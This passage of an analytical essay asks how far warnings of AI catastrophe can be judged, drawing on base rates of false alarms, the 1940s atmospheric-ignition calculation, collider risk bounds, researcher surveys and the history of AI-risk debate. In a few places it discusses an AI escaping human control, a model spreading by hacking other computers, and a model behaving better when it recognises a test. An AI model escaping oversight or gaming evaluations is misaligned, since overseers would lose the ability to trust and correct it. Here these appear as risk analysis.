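Most importantly, four out of 88 is the share of critics' complaints that met the definition, not the share of warnings that turn out to be false. The list leaves out every warning that nobody called an overreaction. The sociologist Allan Mazur provides a better estimate of how often warnings are wrong. He started from 31 public controversies over technology between 1948 and 1971. Another researcher, Edward Lawless, had listed them in a 1977 book, so Mazur could not choose cases by how they had turned out. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* reports that he judged 18 of the warnings valid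 and 13 not. That makes 42% false, though with so few cases the underlying rate could plausibly be from about 25% to 60%.

Mazur also looked for signs that separate true warnings from false alarms. Warnings that began with ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were right more often than those from government agents or campaigners. Warnings that appeared alone were also right more often than those that came during a run of other scares. The amount of publicity made no difference. These signs are weak guides to a single case. Rachel Carson's warning about the insecticide DDT was right, though it did not begin with such research and came during a run of other scares. Warnings about runaway machines also lack both signs, because most began as arguments rather than research findings, and they now appear among many other warnings.

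Acting on a warning can be a good decision even if the warning turns out to be a false alarm. After a new flu strain infected soldiers at a base in New Jersey in 1976, officials noted that every earlier new strain had led to a major epidemic. Epidemics had also come in 1946, 1957 and 1968, which suggested an eleven-year cycle, though three epidemics provide only two intervals. The vaccination campaign cost about $135 million, while the epidemics of 1957 and 1968 had cost the country $7 billion and $3.9 billion. If the vaccine could have prevented losses of that size, it was worth the money as long as the chance of an epidemic was above roughly 2% to 3.5%. This calculation leaves out possible harm from the vaccine, and Hansen and Tickner report that the campaign led to some deaths. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, but others feared that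 it would then reach people too late, as much of the vaccine had in 1957.

### Famous cases and missing disasters

When Sinick introduced his project in *Can we know what to do about AI?* (2013), the researcher Carl Shulman pointed out that many of the cases Sinick and Muehlhauser had listed were known because the forecaster had been right or influential. He said this made the ratio of successes to failures "almost meaningless". Sinick thought "meaningless" was too strong and said he was not simply counting successes and failures.

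Suppose, for illustration, that people issue 1,000 warnings and 100 come true. If historians remember half of the true warnings and one in fifty of the false ones, their list will have 50 true warnings and 18 false ones. They will think that about 74% of warnings come true, when the actual figure is 10%. Someone who collects amusing mistakes will get the opposite impression from the same history. To avoid this bias, a commenter on MIRI's summary suggested choosing a field and a search method first, then studying every long-range prediction the search finds. Mazur's use of an old list comes close to this method.

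Even a fair sample can be impossible to score. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy tried to measure the accuracy of past forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead, and concluded that little can be learned from them. Many forecasts were too vague to score, such as a 1964 forecast that by 2000 automation would have reached "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were. A forecaster who is right half the time is well calibrated if they claimed 50% confidence, but overconfident if they claimed 90%. Wiener gave neither a date nor a probability for mass unemployment, which is largely why Sinick and Dai could not agree on whether he was wrong.

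With warnings of extinction, as with the false missile warnings, the record is also biased because only survivors can look back at it. Imagine 1,000 worlds that all adopt some new technology. In 500 of them it is safe, and in the other 500 it has a 50% chance of killing everyone. About 750 worlds will still have people afterwards, all with a record without extinction. If the survivors treat their survival as evidence, they will conclude that there is a two in three chance that the technology was safe. If they reason that they would have found themselves alive either way, they will stay at one in two. Philosophers disagree about which is right, but a record without extinction doesn't prove much on either view. This applies only to dangers that would have left nobody to record them, unlike a depression or a flu epidemic, which plenty of people would have survived to write about.

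### Choosing what to compare

Suppose a sceptic sets these biases aside and argues that people have adopted many technologies without wiping themselves out, so the next one will probably be safe too. The eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for this kind of argument, called the rule of succession. Assume that every case has the same unknown chance p of disaster, and that before seeing any cases, all values of p from 0 to 1 are equally likely. After n cases without a disaster, the chance of one in the next case is

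∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. After 100 harmless cases the answer is 1/102, or about 1%. This would be an alarming level of risk if the disaster were human extinction, so a long run of good luck provides less comfort than it seems to.

The answer depends almost entirely on which cases a person decides to count, a choice known as the reference class.

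| Reference class | Harmless cases | Chance of disaster next time |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that some people feared could cause a global disaster: the first nuclear explosion, particle colliders and recombinant DNA | 3 | 20% |
| Three computer worms, two trading failures and three false missile warnings | 8 | 10% |
| Major technologies since the steam engine, supposing there are 100 | 100 | 1% |
| Inventions with a US patent | Over 12 million | Under 1 in 12 million |

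Neither the top row nor the bottom row gives a believable estimate. The rule assumes two earlier cases, one of them a disaster, and because the top row has only three real cases, this assumption largely determines its result. Starting instead from a belief equivalent to one disaster in 1,000 imaginary cases would put the chance at about 0.1% after either three or 100 harmless cases. The bottom row has plenty of cases, but most are things like improved hinges, which could never have harmed more than a few people.

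The rule also assumes that the chance stays the same from one case to the next, which is doubtful when each technology is more powerful than the last. People who think AI is an ordinary technology will naturally compare it with electricity and the internet. Butler compared machines with a new species, and what people have done to horses and dogs is a much less comforting precedent for the weaker species. Choosing either comparison already involves a judgement about how AI works.

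A narrower class of cases that share the same mechanism would be more relevant, but it contains fewer cases. If the danger comes from machines that can outthink the people trying to correct them, then only such machines count as trials. Until someone builds one, n is zero and the rule gives a chance of 50%, which is the assumption it started with.

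## Can anyone put a number on the chance of catastrophe?

People can try to work out a risk from theory when there are no past cases to count. Physicists did this in the 1940s, after one of them suggested that an atomic bomb might start a chain reaction in the air and kill everyone. People who want a figure for AI often point to that calculation as a model. It was a good calculation, but it did not produce a probability, and AI researchers lack most of what made it possible.

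### Could a bomb ignite the air?

In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked a few colleagues at Berkeley whether the heat of an atomic bomb could make the nitrogen in the air fuse. Fusion would release energy, which might heat the next layer of air until it fused too, and so on around the world. Hans Bethe, who later led the theory division at the Los Alamos laboratory, worked through the idea and found it extremely unlikely. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the full argument in a secret report, LA-602, but only in 1946, a year after the first bomb test. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, explain the physics, which goes roughly like this:

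1. The reaction most to be feared is between two nitrogen nuclei, because air is mostly nitrogen and nitrogen nuclei break up more easily than oxygen nuclei. At best it releases 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV).
2. Hot nuclei pass some of their energy to electrons, which radiate it away as X-rays. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes without heating more nitrogen.
3. The reaction can spread only if fusion produces energy faster than radiation removes it. The *safety factor* is the rate of loss divided by the rate of production. While it is above 1, the reaction dies out.
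4. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so Konopinski, Teller and Marvin chose deliberately pessimistic values. In their worst case, any two nuclei that touch will fuse, and every fusion releases the full 17.7 MeV.
5. Even then, the safety factor stays above 1 at every temperature. It is lowest just above 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees, where it falls to about 1.6.

The safety factor is the inverse of k. At a safety factor of 1.6, each unit of energy in the hot air produces about 0.6 units of new energy before it escapes.

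That margin is thin when the whole planet is at stake, but it applies only at temperatures no bomb could reach. The helium nuclei from the reaction travel about 57 metres through air, so a bomb would have to heat a ball of air at least that far across in every direction to keep their energy inside. On the figures in LA-602, this would take the energy from splitting more than a thousand tonnes of uranium or plutonium. The first bomb contained about six kilograms. Real explosions heat the air to a few million degrees, less than a ten-thousandth of the temperature at which the margin is thinnest.

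Konopinski, Teller and Marvin still mentioned a "distant probability" that the burning might spread in some less simple way, and called for further work because their argument was complex and had little experimental support. In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge used a specially built accelerator to measure how readily nitrogen fuses. Alexander Zucker, one of the young scientists involved, recalled that nobody told them directly why anyone wanted to know. Nitrogen turned out to fuse less readily than LA-602 had assumed, so the true safety factor is higher than the paper's figure. In 1961 the Soviet Union set off a 50-megaton bomb, about 2,500 times as powerful as the first test, and the air did not ignite.

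### Three in a million

The probability that people quote from this episode comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, not from LA-602. The article was about a conversation with Arthur Compton, who had run the project's Chicago laboratory. According to the passage in AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than "approximately three in one million", and the calculated figure was slightly less. Bethe answered in 1976 that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible".

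Kent asked Bethe about the figure through an intermediary, as he reports in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003). Bethe thought it far too large and suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head". Kent, a physicist, finds it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced it, since LA-602 contains nothing from which to derive a probability. But Compton apparently never corrected Buck's account, so Kent thinks Compton probably did state the figure.

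Compton and Bethe may have meant different things by "chance". The word can refer to a physical chance, such as a uranium atom's chance of decaying in the next hour, which is the same whoever is watching. It can also refer to a degree of belief, which depends on what a person knows. Someone who hasn't yet looked at a tossed coin can reasonably say it has a 50% chance of being heads even though it has already landed.

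The physical chance of igniting the air was zero, or effectively zero, in both 1942 and 1961. Compton's figure makes sense only as a degree of belief, perhaps the chance that the physicists had missed something. In a 1991 interview published in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe said that Compton had never seen the calculations, which would be a good reason for Compton to be less certain. Bethe himself worried at the first test that the bomb might fizzle because of a part he had helped design. Teller wrote to Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risks had been greater at the first test than they would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier conclusions had rested on longer extrapolations. Better evidence can't reduce a physical chance, so Teller must have been describing a degree of belief too.

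Whatever its origin, three in a million is the only limit anyone is known to have set for this risk. With 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, it corresponds to about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting future generations. More people than that were dying in the war every day, so the limit may have seemed strict at the time.

### Colliders and 120 expected deaths

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. After press reports that the collider might destroy the Earth, the laboratory's director asked four physicists to investigate. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, covers three dangers: a black hole, a collapse of empty space into a more stable state, and a "strangelet".

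A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter made partly of particles called strange quarks. If it were stable and had a negative charge, it could attract an ordinary nucleus, absorb it, grow and attract more, until the whole Earth became a ball about 100 metres in radius. Jaffe and colleagues gave theoretical reasons to doubt every step. They also looked at natural versions of the experiment, the cosmic ray collisions that have been happening for billions of years. For the collapse of empty space, they compared about 10⁴⁷ similar natural collisions with the 2 × 10¹¹ planned at RHIC, which puts the risk below about 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

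Strangelets are harder to rule out in this way. When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, any strangelet it makes flies off at nearly the speed of light and would probably break up, while a collider might produce one that is almost at rest. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, therefore considered cosmic rays that collide head-on in space. Slow strangelets from these collisions would end up in new stars and destroy them in explosions resembling supernovae. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy every thousand years. If strangelets increase that number by less than half, the chance of making one must be below 10⁻¹⁹ per collision. RHIC would produce 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, so the risk over ten years is below 2 in 100 million.

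Dar and colleagues called this a "safe and stringent upper bound" and concluded that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. Kent pointed out that this was a mistake, because over that time the bound would allow an average of one dangerous strangelet, which means a 63% chance of at least one. Even over ten years, a 2 in 100 million chance of killing six billion people amounts to up to 120 expected deaths. The most cautious bound from the Brookhaven review, based on the Moon's survival, allowed 60,000 expected deaths. Kent argued that nobody would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. Alvaro De Rújula told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population.

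Kent's multiplication is standard in risk analysis, but it's easy to misread. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death can be fairly confident that the death rate is below 3%, but that doesn't mean three of the next 100 patients will die. The bounds on RHIC are also upper limits, and the true risk may well be zero. Kent argues that the evidence from the stars was not reassuring by itself. Jaffe and colleagues agreed enough to remove an earlier remark about a "comfortable margin of error" and rest their case mainly on theory. They also declined to say what level of risk would be acceptable.

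Kent did suggest a limit for acceptable risk. British rules for nuclear waste required a risk below about one in a million per year for accidents that would typically kill fewer than ten people. Scaling this up to everyone on Earth gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, and counting future generations lowers it to about 10⁻²². Some physicists preferred to compare the risk with the chance of a huge asteroid wiping out humanity, which is about one in a billion a year. Kent replied that an unavoidable danger doesn't justify adding an avoidable one. A better objection is that such a strict limit ignores the benefits of research. Kent partly accepted this, but noted that the physicists had called the risk negligible rather than arguing that it was worth taking.

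### When the calculation is wrong

It is doubtful whether anyone could ever show that a risk is below 10⁻¹⁵. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is only the risk *if the argument is sound*. The full probability is

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose a safety study puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that the study contains a serious flaw. Suppose also that if it does, the chance of catastrophe is one in 1,000. The chance that the study is flawed and a catastrophe happens is then one in a million. The overall risk is therefore about 1,000 times the published figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

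One chance in 1,000 that a safety argument is flawed is not a pessimistic guess. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that scientists would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 medical papers if all journals faced the same scrutiny as the best ones. The argument about head-on cosmic rays has around 30 steps. If each had one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, far above the calculated risk. RHIC had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the safety argument ignored the fact that only survivors can look back. After correcting for this, the upper bound on the risk was still less than one in a trillion a year.

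In another example, from *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), Frank Wilczek, one of the four reviewers, ruled out black holes at existing accelerators in 1999 using assumptions that later advances in string theory undermined. A physicist at CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics, once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). No reader could be that sure a long argument had no mistakes.

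Ord applies this to the bomb calculation. Wartime secrecy prevented any outside review, and physicists from the same laboratory later made a serious mistake in similar work. For the Castle Bravo test of 1954, they assumed that one form of lithium, lithium-7, would contribute nothing, and the bomb was about three times as powerful as predicted. Ord would want the chance of a major error in the bomb calculation to be below 1%, and doubts that it was.

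Leaving out a reaction is the kind of flaw that could have mattered in LA-602, but the size of the error matters too. A threefold error makes a bomb much more dangerous to people nearby, but is far too small to make up a ten-thousandfold shortfall in temperature. The chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed therefore depends on the argument's margin for error, which was large for the bomb.

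Independent arguments also help. If two arguments for safety each have one chance in 1,000 of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. In 2008, physicists defended the Large Hadron Collider at CERN with three layers of argument. Any microscopic black holes it made should evaporate. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, and then cosmic rays would already have left some trapped inside the Earth without destroying it. If they lost their charge too, they would either grow too slowly to matter or already have destroyed certain dense stars that astronomers can still see.

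None of this changes moderate probabilities much. Raising 10% to 10.001% makes no difference to any decision, and the correction lowers very high estimates. Suppose someone calculates a 90% chance of disaster, but there is a 30% chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the chance of disaster is 10%. The overall figure falls to 66%. This matters for AI because most published estimates are moderate or high.

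### What AI researchers say

In the best-known survey of AI researchers, Katja Grace and others questioned 2,778 of them in 2023. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), they asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 who answered this question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high answers.

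The wording of the question made some difference. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports a mean estimate of 14.4% when the question set a limit of 100 years. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

Who is asked makes more difference. When the organisers of a public event about extinction at Harvard asked the audience a similar question, the mean answer was 50.5%. People who attend such an event are probably more worried than most, and the question was also slightly different.

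Other surveys covered related questions. For *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, who expected superintelligence to arrive less than 30 years after machines with high-level intelligence. In November 2026, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. Researchers could hold that view about policy whether they put the chance of catastrophe at 1% or 50%.

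Individuals' estimates of the chance of catastrophe cover almost the whole range from 0 to 100%. The table draws on AI Impacts; Shendruk's *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026); *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025); and Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026).

| Who | Estimate | Of what | By when, or on what condition |
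|---|---|---|---|
| Two self-described AI optimists | About 1% | A catastrophic AI takeover | No date |
| Anthropic's head of alignment science | Over 10% | AI killing all humans | Within a decade |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10–25% | Something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation | No date |
| Yoshua Bengio, AI researcher | 20% | A "catastrophic" outcome | No date |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Human extinction | No date |
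| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Human extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |

These figures are hard to compare because they differ in timescale, assumptions and outcome. A 70% chance within three years is about 33% a year, while 10% within ten years is about 1% a year. But the 70% figure assumes that governments and companies do nothing, so someone who expects them to act could agree with it and still give a low overall estimate. A catastrophe for civilisation also need not kill everyone. AI Impacts had earlier quoted Paul Christiano as putting the chance of extinction at 10–20%, but he avoided giving a figure in September 2026. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

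Shendruk objects that such percentages sound scientific but have no data behind them. She is right that they are not measurements, but a lack of data is not evidence that the risk is low, and anyone who decides to ignore the risk is also relying on an unstated estimate. Her article also shows how easily details get lost, since it restates "within the next decade" as "by 2030", which cuts ten years to about four.

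Waiting won't settle the matter quickly either. One forecaster might give a 10% chance of extinction in the next decade and another 0.1%. Extinction would leave no one to compare their forecasts, and if humanity survives the decade, someone who had trusted them equally should then favour the second by only about 53% to 47%.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers joined the advisory panel of a new institute for AI safety because he did not know how worried to be. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) notes that reducing the risk by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives on average. The multiplication is correct, but it applies to a particular project only if there is some reason to think the project would reduce the risk by 0.1%. Nobody can estimate from a survey whether a project would do that, reduce the risk by a millionth as much, or increase it.

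### A "Compton constant" for AI

Tegmark wants AI companies to produce better estimates than surveys do. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reports that he and three students proposed calculating a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," he told the newspaper. He thinks a figure agreed by several companies would create the political will for global safety rules. He himself put the chance that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat at 90%.

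The name is unfortunate, because Compton's figure probably never came from a calculation. It has also changed in the retelling, with the Guardian and Horgan both giving it as one in three *million*, a ninth of what Buck wrote. The physicists calculated whether a reaction could sustain itself, and found that it couldn't. Companies that wanted to follow their example would try to show that a particular AI system could not escape control, and would publish a percentage only if they couldn't show this.

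In a comment on the July 2026 open letter about pacing AI, Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the Manhattan Project had thought it might ignite the atmosphere and went ahead with the test anyway. Zhao feared that competition with China would lead AI developers to take similar risks. Someone replied online that this was bad history, because the physicists had ruled out ignition before the test and had never risked the planet.

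The reply is right about the physics, and probably about what most of the physicists believed. But Wiescher and Langanke write that the physicists could not call ignition impossible, because they had no measurements of nitrogen fusion in 1945. Nobody outside the project had checked their reasoning either, so they went ahead with a strong argument that had received little scrutiny. Zhao's fear about competition doesn't depend on the comparison. If anything, the comparison makes AI developers look better than they should, since they have no equivalent argument.

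### What a calculation for AI would need

Some parts of such an argument exist for AI, but none is complete.

| What the physicists had | Closest equivalent for AI | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A short list of possible reactions | Self-improvement, copying, cascades, growing dependence | A reason to think the list is complete |
| A maximum rate of energy production | Estimates of r, the returns to software research | Agreement on whether r is above 1, and any firm maximum |
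| A known rate of energy loss | Shortages of chips, and people who notice and intervene | Measurements of how well these work against a capable machine |
| Later laboratory tests on nitrogen nuclei | Experiments on small groups of AI agents | A reason to expect more capable agents to behave the same way |
| Explosions far cooler than the danger point | Tests of each new model's abilities | A known danger point |

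The second row may be the most important. The physicists did not know how readily nitrogen fuses, but they knew the size of a nucleus and could use it to set a rough limit on how bad things could get. AI researchers have no theory of intelligence that provides a similar limit, and the physical limits on computing are probably too far above human ability to serve as one.

Nitrogen nuclei also behave the same way in a laboratory as in a fireball, but an AI model might recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would.

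Calculations for narrower dangers look more promising. Suppose developers want to know whether a model could spread by breaking into other computers. In tests, one attempt in 200 succeeds, and each copy can make about 50 attempts before someone shuts it down. Then k is 0.25, and the process dies out. But if they follow LA-602 and choose pessimistic values, say by doubling both numbers, k is 1 and there is no margin left. They would then know they needed better defences before releasing the model, without estimating the probability of extinction. They would have to repeat the calculation for every new model, and it would not cover dangers they hadn't thought of.

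Combining such results into one figure is much harder. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues multiply the chances that a catastrophe starts, becomes global and kills everyone. If each chance could be anywhere from 2% to 50%, the product could be anywhere from eight in a million to one in eight. This range stretches from near Compton's limit to well above the median in the 2023 survey.

Biologists had to decide how to handle a possible catastrophe without a figure for its probability. In 1974, when some of them feared that combining DNA from different organisms might create deadly new germs, they agreed to pause certain experiments, and the next year they allowed most of the work to resume under strict rules. Paul Berg, who had led the committee that asked for the pause, said later that they had overestimated the risks but "had no data as a basis for deciding". They relaxed the rules over the following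 decades as experiments turned out to be mostly safe. AI developers could relax rules based on experience in the same way only for dangers that appear on a small scale first.

Few people have said how much risk from AI they would accept. The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he might accept a risk of up to 2% in return for answers to humanity's greatest questions. AI Impacts calculates that this equals about 160 million expected deaths. A 2% risk is also more than 6,000 times Compton's limit. Kent recommended that people agree on a limit before an experiment and involve experts who have no stake in it. Finding such experts would be difficult for AI because many of the leading ones work for AI companies.

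Even a 1% chance of catastrophe is over 3,000 times Compton's limit, so someone who accepted that limit would not need to know whether the chance is 1% or 90%. To go ahead, they would need an argument showing that the risk is no more than a few in a million, including the chance that the argument is wrong. A sceptic can reply that this limit is too strict for a technology with such large benefits, but would then have to say what the limit should be.

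## Has discussion of AI risk kept pace with the machines?

*AI Risk & Opportunity* reprints a 1970 passage in which I. J. Good hoped that by 1980 people would have "thoroughly discussed" the safeguards against an "ultraintelligent machine", and proposed an association for the purpose. He thought it was not too early to start, because even if such a machine was unlikely to arrive soon, its effects would be enormous.

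Discussion of AI risk has grown enormously since 2023. Companies have begun promising to act, but few governments have passed binding laws.

### Good's missing association

Good's deadline passed almost unnoticed. The timeline has only five entries from 1971 to 1993, and one of these is a novel and another is by Good himself. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that intelligent machines threaten our existence but that people have little choice about building them. He expected a virus or an asteroid to destroy any civilisation that stopped growing.

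The timeline lists new ideas, so it leaves out people who repeated old ones. But there seems to have been little debate to record. When a reader complained that the timeline ignored sceptics, its compiler, Luke Muehlhauser, asked who had criticised the idea of an intelligence explosion before 1993, and nobody in the exchange named anyone.

The silence was partly because the machines were disappointing. Funders cut AI budgets in the mid-1970s and again in the late 1980s, so for most of this period the discussion was hardly falling behind. But people lost a head start on slow work, such as finding out how to make a machine that accepts correction.

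In the 1990s the discussion moved to mailing lists. Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others worked out many of their later ideas on the extropians list, which started in 1991 for enthusiasts of radical technology. Subscribers had agreed to keep the early discussions private, so outsiders could not follow them.

Something like Good's association appeared in 2000, when Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, now MIRI. It originally aimed to speed up the arrival of superintelligent AI, but turned to the risks over the next few years. Mainstream researchers were still unconvinced. In 2009 the main professional society for AI held a meeting on the field's long-term future at the Asilomar conference centre in California, and the panel reported overall scepticism about both an intelligence explosion and a large-scale loss of control.

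### From research to prohibition

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the arguments about AI risk to a wide audience while neural networks were suddenly improving. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with dangerous technology, published an open letter whose signers included Stephen Hawking and Stuart Russell. The signers made the uncontroversial request for research on making AI reliable and beneficial.

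The requests then became more demanding. In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the same institute published a letter asking laboratories to pause the training of more powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but the leading companies carried on. That December, AI Impacts noted that Google had just announced its "largest and most capable AI model". In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war but committed them to no specific action.

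In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. Over 100,000 people signed. In ten years the requests had gone from research to a pause to a ban, and companies had acted only on the request for research.

The range of people discussing AI risk has also widened since the mailing lists of the 1990s. The backers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a call to keep humans in charge of AI, include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders.

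Some of this growth is measurable:

- **Papers**: The Emerging Technology Observatory, a research project at Georgetown University, estimated in 2024 that yearly output of papers on AI safety had roughly quadrupled between 2017 and 2022. They still made up only about 2% of all AI papers.
- **Legislatures**: Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that mentions of AI in the legislatures of 75 countries had risen ninefold since 2016. That is a doubling about every two and a half years.
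- **Public opinion**: The Pew Research Center found that 50% of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in 2025, up from 37% in 2021.

These are imperfect measures of the discussion Good wanted. A legislator who mentions AI may be talking about jobs or subsidies, and papers on AI safety include work on much smaller dangers than a loss of control. Still, all three measures rose, and the subject was clearly not being ignored in 2026.

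### Two faster fields, and a slower one

In other fields, people have gone from a warning to a rule much more quickly. The biologists' pause of 1974 grew out of worries about work like Paul Berg's. In 1972 he had combined the DNA of a cancer-causing virus with other DNA. He planned to put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but colleagues persuaded him not to. Biologists kept to the pause even though many disagreed with it. In February 1975 participants at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines for ending it, along with a ban on the most dangerous experiments. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made similar rules a condition of its funding.

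The process took about two years. Congress considered several bills but passed none, so a company that took no NIH money could legally ignore the guidelines. The guidelines worked because most of the researchers depended on the NIH for funding.

The response to ozone depletion took longer. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In September 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, a binding treaty to cut CFC production, which took effect in 1989. The first version only required halving production of the main CFCs, and governments agreed in 1990 to phase them out completely.

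A handful of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, with DuPont making about a quarter. AI also has few leading developers, but they are in rival countries, and no single funder can cut off funding to all of them.

Ozone loss was also measurable. In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen sharply each spring, and anyone with the right instrument could check. But governments signed the treaty before scientists had firmly established the cause of the hole, and the biologists acted before anyone had measured any harm. Visible harm speeds up agreement, but people have reached agreement without conclusive proof.

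Substitutes may have mattered most. Manufacturers could replace the gas in spray cans fairly cheaply, and biologists could keep working by using weakened bacteria unlikely to survive outside a laboratory. DuPont shelved its search for substitute refrigerants around 1980 and resumed it in 1986, when regulation looked likely, so the prospect of a rule helped produce the substitute that made the rule acceptable. AI companies might also develop substitutes if they expected a law against machines that nobody can correct. But a substitute for CFCs only has to cool a refrigerator, whereas AI companies want to sell the abilities that worry people, such as acting without approval.

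A less well-known dispute shows what can happen without these advantages. Some astronomers want to send messages to possible alien civilisations, and others fear this could attract hostile attention. There was no harm to measure, and anyone with a powerful enough transmitter could go ahead. AI Impacts describes how critics called for a conference in 2006, a committee drafted principles in 2007 that nobody adopted, and 28 scientists and business leaders asked for a worldwide discussion in 2015. The dispute was still unresolved in 2023.

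How slow the response to AI looks by comparison depends on the starting date. The European Union's AI Act, the first broad binding law on the subject, came into force in 2024, 54 years after Good's paper, nine after the 2015 letter and only one after the letters of 2023. The ozone comparison starts with a finding about specific chemicals, while Good was writing about a machine that nobody knew how to build. Counting from 2015 seems fairest, and on that basis the response to AI was slower than the response to recombinant DNA but comparable to the response to ozone depletion, although AI, unlike CFCs, became more capable while governments negotiated.

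### Too early

Around the time of the 2015 letter, some leading researchers thought the discussion was premature. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014) that it was a mistake to worry about anyone developing malevolent AI in the next few hundred years.

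Ng's comparison works if people can safely wait until the problem is close, as they could with overpopulation on Mars, which would develop over generations and in full view. When to start preparing for a danger depends on how long preparation takes as well as how far away the danger is. If AI safeguards take as long as the ozone treaty did, people who wanted them ready by 2026 had to start in 2013, before Ng and Brooks made their remarks.

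The forecast behind Brooks's remark has also held up poorly. Amodei points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models could barely program four years earlier, and now do most of the programming at the leading AI companies. Brooks was talking about malevolence, and a machine can program well without being malevolent. But several of the dangers in this debate, including the one Wiener described in 1960, don't require malevolence.

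### Too late

Yudkowsky makes nearly the opposite claim in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He starts from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke seep into a room where people were filling in questionnaires. When people were alone, 75% reported the smoke. If people in groups of three had acted independently, someone would have reported it in 98% of the groups, but someone did in only 38%, apparently because each person saw the others staying calm.

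Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm creates *common knowledge* of a fire, meaning that everyone knows about it, knows that everyone else knows, and so on. People can then leave without looking foolish. He claims that no event will do this for advanced AI before it is too late, because even experts often can't tell how close a breakthrough is. In 1901, for example, Wilbur Wright told his brother that people would not fly for fifty years, but the two flew in 1903.

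Katja Grace replied in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021) that this is the wrong comparison. People deal with many dangers that have no alarm by gathering evidence and arguing about it. Strangers in a smoky room have a few minutes and don't speak, while people worried about AI have had years to talk and can make it less embarrassing to admit fear. She doubts that the discussion needs one decisive signal when it can respond to many weaker ones.

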